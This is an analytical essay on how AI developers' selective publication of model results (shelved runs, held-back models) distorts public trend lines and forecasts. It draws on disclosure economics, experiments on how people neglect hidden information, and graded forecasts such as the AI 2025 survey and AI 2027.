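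GPT-4.5's score of 137.6 is about two points above Epoch's line for non-reasoning models, although many people considered the model proof of a plateau. If OpenAI had shelved it, pre-reasoning progress would have looked slower: refitting the line to Epoch's published scores without GPT-4.5 lowers the slope from 6.4 points a year to 5.8. GPT-4.5 affects the line only because Epoch treats reasoning models separately. On a single combined line, it would not have been a record, because the reasoning model o1 had scored about 143 two months earlier.

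Epoch AI tested whether its conclusions depend on how it chooses models. It compared record-setting models with all the main numbered releases from three companies, and also filled in the days between records so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Its conclusions held under each method, which is good evidence that choosing among published models doesn't create the acceleration. The tests can't rule out an effect from the companies' earlier decisions about what to publish, because they all leave out models without public scores. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score.

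In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, which no other model in Epoch's September 1 data beat. OpenAI was holding back Astra in mid-August, when Epoch's trend line was two points above the best public score. From public scores alone, that gap could have been the start of a slowdown. The trend line, fitted only to models released by June, predicted 165.3 for September 3, the day Astra came out. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score as 166. One correct prediction is modest support for the method, and scores can shift by about a point as Epoch updates its data.

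Mythos Preview shows how much a single disclosure can change the slope of a short trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own version of the index, on which Mythos scored far above earlier models. Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The essay puts the scores, read off a graph, at roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 in February and 161 for Mythos in April, a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had published the same Mythos score four months later, the rate would have been 16 points a year, almost exactly the old trend.

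Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Mythos is a single data point and may reflect a one-off increase in training computation. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the earlier trend line.

### Progress rates

Multiplying the typical gain of a new model by the number of runs a company can carry out overestimates the rate of progress, as in the first worked model. A calendar trend gives a fair estimate of how quickly public models improve, but it underestimates the rate of progress inside the companies when delays are lengthening and overestimates it when they are shrinking. A forecaster who doesn't know how the delays are changing can't tell which error applies.

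Comparing two groups is riskier, because even a constant filter distorts the comparison if it is stricter for one group. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, an Epoch AI analysis, compares models that anyone can download with those that companies keep on their own servers, and includes only models with enough public test results. If the leading closed developers hold back stronger models than the open ones do, the true gap is larger than four months. An error of a month or two is plausible, because Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* found that Mythos Preview was ahead of the models on general sale by that much on average on many good benchmarks.

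### Plateaus

Selective announcement can hide a real plateau or create a false one. Developers can hide a real one by shelving large models that disappoint, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that looking only at record-setting models has a similar effect. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training computation, even though the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. Behemoth used more than three times as much as GPT-4 without clearly beating its rivals. An analyst who estimates the benefit of scale only from the best models will therefore leave out some of the runs in which scale helped least.

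A long gap between releases is some evidence of a plateau, but less than it seems. In the first worked model, the company shelves its next two models after about one release in ten. Customers then wait at least 18 months for an improvement, even though the technology is as productive as ever.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the longest flat stretch on Epoch's index came after GPT-4, which held the top score for roughly a year. No other model had led for much more than three months. Claude 3 Opus ended that run in February 2024 with a gain of only 0.3 points. An observer at the time could reasonably have suspected a plateau, without knowing that OpenAI had abandoned Arrakis or that the work that led to o1 already existed by November 2023. The public record did not show whether that failure or that success would matter more in the years ahead.

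### Timelines

Errors in the slope matter much more for distant milestones than errors in the level. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, 6.5 doublings short of the milestone Kwa and colleagues chose, which was one month of work, or 167 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, a model would reach that milestone in early 2029. Faisal (2026), relaying The Information's account in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and the best models could handle roughly a week's work. At that rate, starting from o3, a model would reach the milestone in spring 2027, nearly two years earlier.

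A hidden model that is one doubling ahead brings the forecast date forward by seven months on the slower trend and by less than four on the faster one. A forecaster in 2025 would have gained more from knowing that the trend was about to steepen than from seeing every hidden model. The exception is a hidden model that reveals a new method, as the early work on o1 did, because seeing it would have warned the forecaster of the steeper trend.

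Hidden failures lead forecasters who count runs or dollars to predict milestones too early. In the first worked model, someone who expects 2.5 points a month will predict reaching a milestone 60 points away in 24 months, when the public rate implies about 34. A forecast that assumes spending will soon reach a limit would have the same error, because the remaining money will buy fewer advances than past releases suggest.

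These dates also apply mainly to work that a computer can score. METR's latest update added tasks that require judgement, and its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

When companies hide successes, the direction of the forecasting error depends on how the forecaster defines the milestone. If companies hold back their best models, a forecast based on the public trend will be too late for the date when some company first has a system that can do a month's work. But holding models back also delays the date when anyone can buy such a system, so a forecast of that date will be too early if it is based on years when companies released their models quickly.

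## Whether forecasters correct for what goes unreported

The forecaster in the examples above makes errors by taking published results at face value. Forecasters who know that companies hide some results can try to correct for this. A well-known economic argument implies that rational readers would do so almost perfectly, but in experiments many people don't. AI forecasters seem to consider hidden results, but some correct too much or in the wrong direction.

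### Why silence should not last, and why it does

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller cannot gain by hiding bad news from rational buyers. Suppose a company has tested a model whose score is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The company can publish the score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If buyers took silence to mean an average score of 3, a company with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Buyers would then realise that a silent company must have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a company with a 3 would publish as well. Buyers would now expect an average of 1.5 from a silent company, so a company with a 2 would also publish. Only a company with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

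Unravelling requires that publishing costs nothing, that buyers can trust what they read, and that they know the company has a result. AI developers don't meet the first condition, because an account of a failed run helps their rivals. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, treats such costs as an obvious reason for silence and asks why managers also withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's earnings. Dye answers by dropping the third condition. If investors can't be sure that a manager has anything to disclose, they can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

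A second example shows how much cover this gives. Scores now run from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and there is a chance q that the company has no finished model to report. It publishes any score above t, where t is what readers should expect of a silent company:

t = [q·50 + (1 − q)·(t/100)·(t/2)] ÷ [q + (1 − q)·(t/100)]

The first term in the numerator represents companies with no result, whose eventual model readers expect to score 50. The second represents companies hiding scores below t, which average t/2. The solution is t = 100·√q/(1 + √q). If q is 25%, companies hide any score below 33, and half of all silent companies have no result. If q is 4%, they hide only scores below 17. As q approaches zero, so does t, and companies again disclose every score.

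When readers treat silence as uninformative, companies can gain by hiding more results. If q is 25% and readers expect a silent company to score 50, the company can gain by hiding every score below 50 instead of only those below 33. Silent companies would then average 35, so readers would overestimate their scores by an average of 15 points.

Outsiders seldom know whether an AI developer has finished a large run, so Dye's model fits most hidden failures fairly well. It fits less well once a company has publicly named a model, as Meta did with Behemoth, because the company can no longer plausibly claim that it had nothing to report. Both arguments also assume that the company wants to look as strong as possible. If a developer sometimes hides its best models, its silence is harder to interpret than either argument implies.

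### How people treat missing information in experiments

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a simple game in which a sender holds private information and chooses whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback, so withholding it was a sensible choice for senders.

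Investors face a similar problem when fund companies choose which results to advertise. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile, when a random choice of funds would have put it near the 50th. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as representative unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In a further experiment, a simple cue about the full set of funds removed the bias when the company was large and well known. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand selection well enough but tend not to think about the results they haven't been shown.

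*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on that mechanism. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 that the participant had chosen. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to reach three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

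Suppose the first number is 130, the participant guesses "above", and the other five are 150, 110, 110, 70 and 50. The computer shows 150 and both 110s. The four visible numbers average 125. The two missing numbers must be below 100, so a careful participant would count each as 70, the average of 50, 70 and 90, and answer about 107. The true average of all six numbers is about 103.

A control group received the same information, but the computer displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number. The two groups' estimates differed substantially. Few people in the first group corrected partially. Among participants who answered in a consistent way, 87% either corrected exactly or ignored the hidden numbers completely.

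Enke then tested whether the second kind found the correction too hard or never thought of it. In two versions of the task, a participant who had guessed "above" could be certain that any hidden number was a 70, so the correction was equally easy in both. In the version whose visible numbers were harder to average, participants ignored the hidden ones more often, even though they spent longer on the task. An on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. Both results suggest that participants had often not thought of the hidden numbers.

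These participants are imperfect stand-ins for people who forecast AI. Someone who has followed the field for years is much more likely to think of hidden models than someone doing a short laboratory task, and has more time to allow for them. But the professionals in the advertising experiment also had relevant experience, and it didn't protect them. Forecasters also face a harder problem, because AI companies don't reveal their rule for choosing what to publish. And forecasters rarely get the kind of feedback that might have helped the receivers in the disclosure game. OpenAI, for example, took almost 21 months to publish the loss that let outsiders check their theories about GPT-4.5.

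### The AI 2025 survey

A survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, gives some direct evidence. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 people's predictions of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, during the debate over whether scaling had stopped producing large gains.

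Most participants were not veteran forecasters. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of them had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A few had strong records, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third.

| Question | Latest value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
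|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

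Respondents' forecasts for Cybench were much too low. Many reasoned that laboratories would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest dangerous hacking ability and draw scrutiny. Unlike many of Enke's participants, these respondents considered missing results, but on this account they overcorrected for them.

The evidence for that account is thin. Epoch AI offers it as a guess based on the few dozen of 345 respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts. People who write down their reasons may also think more about disclosure than those who don't. Epoch AI also gives another cause, that some respondents called the benchmark hard and did not extrapolate its trend.

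An outdated starting figure may explain as much of the forecasting error as any theory about laboratories being reluctant to report results. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error.

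The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and chemical weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI thinks respondents may again have overrated the company's reluctance to report bad news, but that this explains a small part of the forecast at most. The same reluctance should have lowered their forecasts for hacking and for models acting autonomously, but those forecasts were 60% and 65%. Respondents seem mainly to have doubted that a chatbot could help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon. Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so this one outcome is weak evidence about the forecasters' judgment.

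The median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the outcome, but only because two errors offset each other. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3, which the organisers listed as 24% to allow for uncertainty about its cost. People who answered before the announcement were too cautious, with a median about 30 points too low, and people who answered afterwards overreacted to the announced success, with a median about 10 points too high. The 25% was OpenAI's own measurement, and o3 never scored above about 19% on Epoch's tests, which decided the outcome. The retrospective's author admits to the same overreaction, having expected the score to pass 50% by the end of the year.

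The outcome data are also incomplete. The highest RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. If either would have scored higher, the forecast that looks accurate was too low.

Respondents missed revenue by far more than they missed any benchmark. Only 58% of those who gave an 80% range for revenue captured the outcome, compared with 70% for Cybench. The starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, was again out of date. The median respondent multiplied it by about 3.4. The same multiple of the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given $22 billion, still well short of the outcome. Most of the miss came from underestimating sales growth, not from a gap in what the companies had revealed.

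### How the AI 2027 forecasters treat hidden models

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, includes a gap between internal and public models. In it, a fictional American company finishes a model called Agent-1 and uses it to speed up its own research. The group's follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compares the scenario with events and reports that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

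A reader of these grades suggested that customers had been getting the best coding agents only about a month after the companies' own staff. The scenario, which was built around hidden models, had led the reader to expect a delay of at least four months. One of the forecasters agreed and said they had forgotten to mention the shorter delay in their review. By summer 2026, the forecasters were separately estimating how much public and internal models speed up research, after previously using one number for both.

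The forecasters were more careful about hidden training runs. Their best guess in early 2026 was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, but they attached "extremely wide uncertainty" to this because companies disclose so little about training. They also kept the qualifiers when they repeated SemiAnalysis's sentence about OpenAI's pretraining, presenting it as a general guess among outsiders that nobody has confirmed. This allows for unannounced runs, but it doesn't include a numerical discount for failed ones.

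Seven of the forecasters' 15 measurable predictions for 2025 concerned computing. They gave this category less weight because they considered the amount of computing much more certain than how capable it would make a model. This choice affects the estimate, since the individual predictions give a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. By summer 2026, after dropping some old predictions, they put the pace at 70% to 90%.

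The clearest case of forecasters discounting what a developer reports is their treatment of staff surveys. Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI speeds up their coding, and the average answer rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Subtracting 1 gives the extra speed, which grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters suspected that employees overestimate the benefit. They also thought that Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend, had made recent progress look faster than it was. Adjusting for Mythos Preview alone lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months.

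Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, settled on a present speed-up of 2 times and a doubling time of five months. He expects that at a speed-up of about 20 times, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Using the employees' figure of 4 times and the two-month doubling time without adjustment would give about five months. Discounting for biased reports therefore delays the forecast by well over a year, which is probably more than any single hidden model would change it.

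Outside measurements support discounting announced productivity gains but don't show by how much. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools available in early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. A later METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Announced gains probably overrepresent enthusiastic users and the later study underrepresents them, so the true speed-up is likely to lie somewhere in the wide range between the two.

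Kokotajlo also argued that a bias in the survey would not distort the trend unless it was growing. This holds if employees exaggerate the extra speed by a constant proportion. But if they exaggerate their total speed by, say, 20% each time, the true figures would be 1.04 and 3.33 times. The extra speed would then have grown 56-fold rather than twelvefold, with a doubling time of little more than a month, so the constant bias would have hidden some of the acceleration.

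### Forecasts that expected too little

Some of the best-known errors in AI forecasting came from expecting too little progress, whereas hidden failures should make forecasters expect too much if they simply believe company announcements. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used several comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate when developers could afford enough computation to train an AI as capable as a person. Its estimate, in the 2050s, now looks far too late.

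Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, and later estimates put it at about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, effective computation (the amount available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) grew 3.6-fold a year in the forecast but 10.7-fold in reality. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. Correcting the rates moves the date given by a 2023 update of Cotra's model from 2043 to 2030.

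Cotra started from a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress, partly because researchers could optimise directly for such narrow, well-defined tests, and nobody could yet do that for a human-level AI. This was a reasonable discount for flattering published evidence, but it made the forecast worse. On a logarithmic scale, the discount accounts for roughly a third of the forecast's error on algorithmic progress. The rest came from the study itself, which measured an easy task where researchers had less left to improve.

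A similar adjustment towards slower progress seems so far to have worked better for Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters. Lifland distrusted the group's original model, which expected a superhuman programmer in December 2028, and used 2030 as a personal estimate. Lifland now thinks the later date looks more accurate, though the event hasn't happened yet. Since the other forecaster was wrong to adjust towards slower progress, doing so is not in itself a reliable correction.

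The direction of these errors is weak evidence about hidden failures. *Biological Anchors* relied on an academic study, not company announcements. *AI 2027* and the survey's SWE-bench forecast were too high, while the survey's Cybench and revenue forecasts were too low. Most of these forecasts were also about public results by a certain date, and hidden failures have little effect on such forecasts. Hidden failures distort forecasts of what the next run or the next billion dollars will achieve more, but forecasters seldom publish those in a form that anyone can grade.

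A 200-fold error in computing is also large enough to hide any effect of selective announcement. Forecasters could be neglecting failed runs, as Enke's participants neglected hidden numbers, and the published record of their errors would look much the same as if they were not.

### Corrections forecasters can apply

The easiest correction is to write down what is missing before making the estimate: how many attempts there might have been, which models have no scores, and who decided what to publish. Enke's reminder and the cue about the full set of funds both support this, and neither required statistical training. The benefit may be smaller for people who already think about hidden models. The Cybench forecasts suggest that these people need more help judging the size of the gap than remembering that it exists.

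Forecasters can correct for unreported results better by estimating what the best model will be able to do separately from whether anyone will publish the result, two questions that the survey's respondents seem to have merged. If there is an 80% chance that some model will reach a given score and a 75% chance that someone would then report it, the chance of seeing that score is 60%. The chance of a report is often higher than it seems, because only one developer or outside tester has to publish the score. If three developers had each reached it and each independently had a 50% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all three would keep quiet is 12.5%. The actual chance would be somewhat higher, because the same fear of scrutiny would affect them all. But the government's test of o1 shows that a score can become public without the developer reporting it.

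Checking a forecast's starting point takes less judgement. In the survey, outdated baselines account for perhaps half of the error in the Cybench forecast and two-fifths of the error in the revenue forecast. Forecasters should look for results from outside testers as well as those in launch announcements, and note who measured each one. On FrontierMath, Epoch's best result for o3 was about a quarter below OpenAI's. A gap for one model on one test doesn't justify cutting every company's figures by a quarter, but it is a good reason not to mix company and outside scores in one trend.

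A range is safer than an adjusted single number for the quantities that companies hide most. Astral Codex Ten cites a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* treated crucial inputs such as algorithmic progress as fixed values. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median forecast. A range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithmic progress would have shown that the whole result depended on this input, even if Cotra didn't know which end was right. For unreleased models, the range has to extend in both directions.

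The *AI 2027* forecasters also publish a detailed forecast, measure how fast events are moving along it, and rescale the remaining dates. This corrects for every source of bias, including ones nobody has identified. At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's final stretch from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. The correction is only as accurate as the measurements. The group's best-known graph of coding ability contained an error, and actual progress was 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it.

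Forecasters who rescale also learn only about results that become public. They could get some practice on hidden results by recording guesses about specific unreleased models, such as whether a model beat its predecessor or how large a training run was, and scoring those guesses when a company publishes the figures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in late 2026 would have let them score many such guesses, including whether GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and whether most new Claude models needed more than 10^26 operations.
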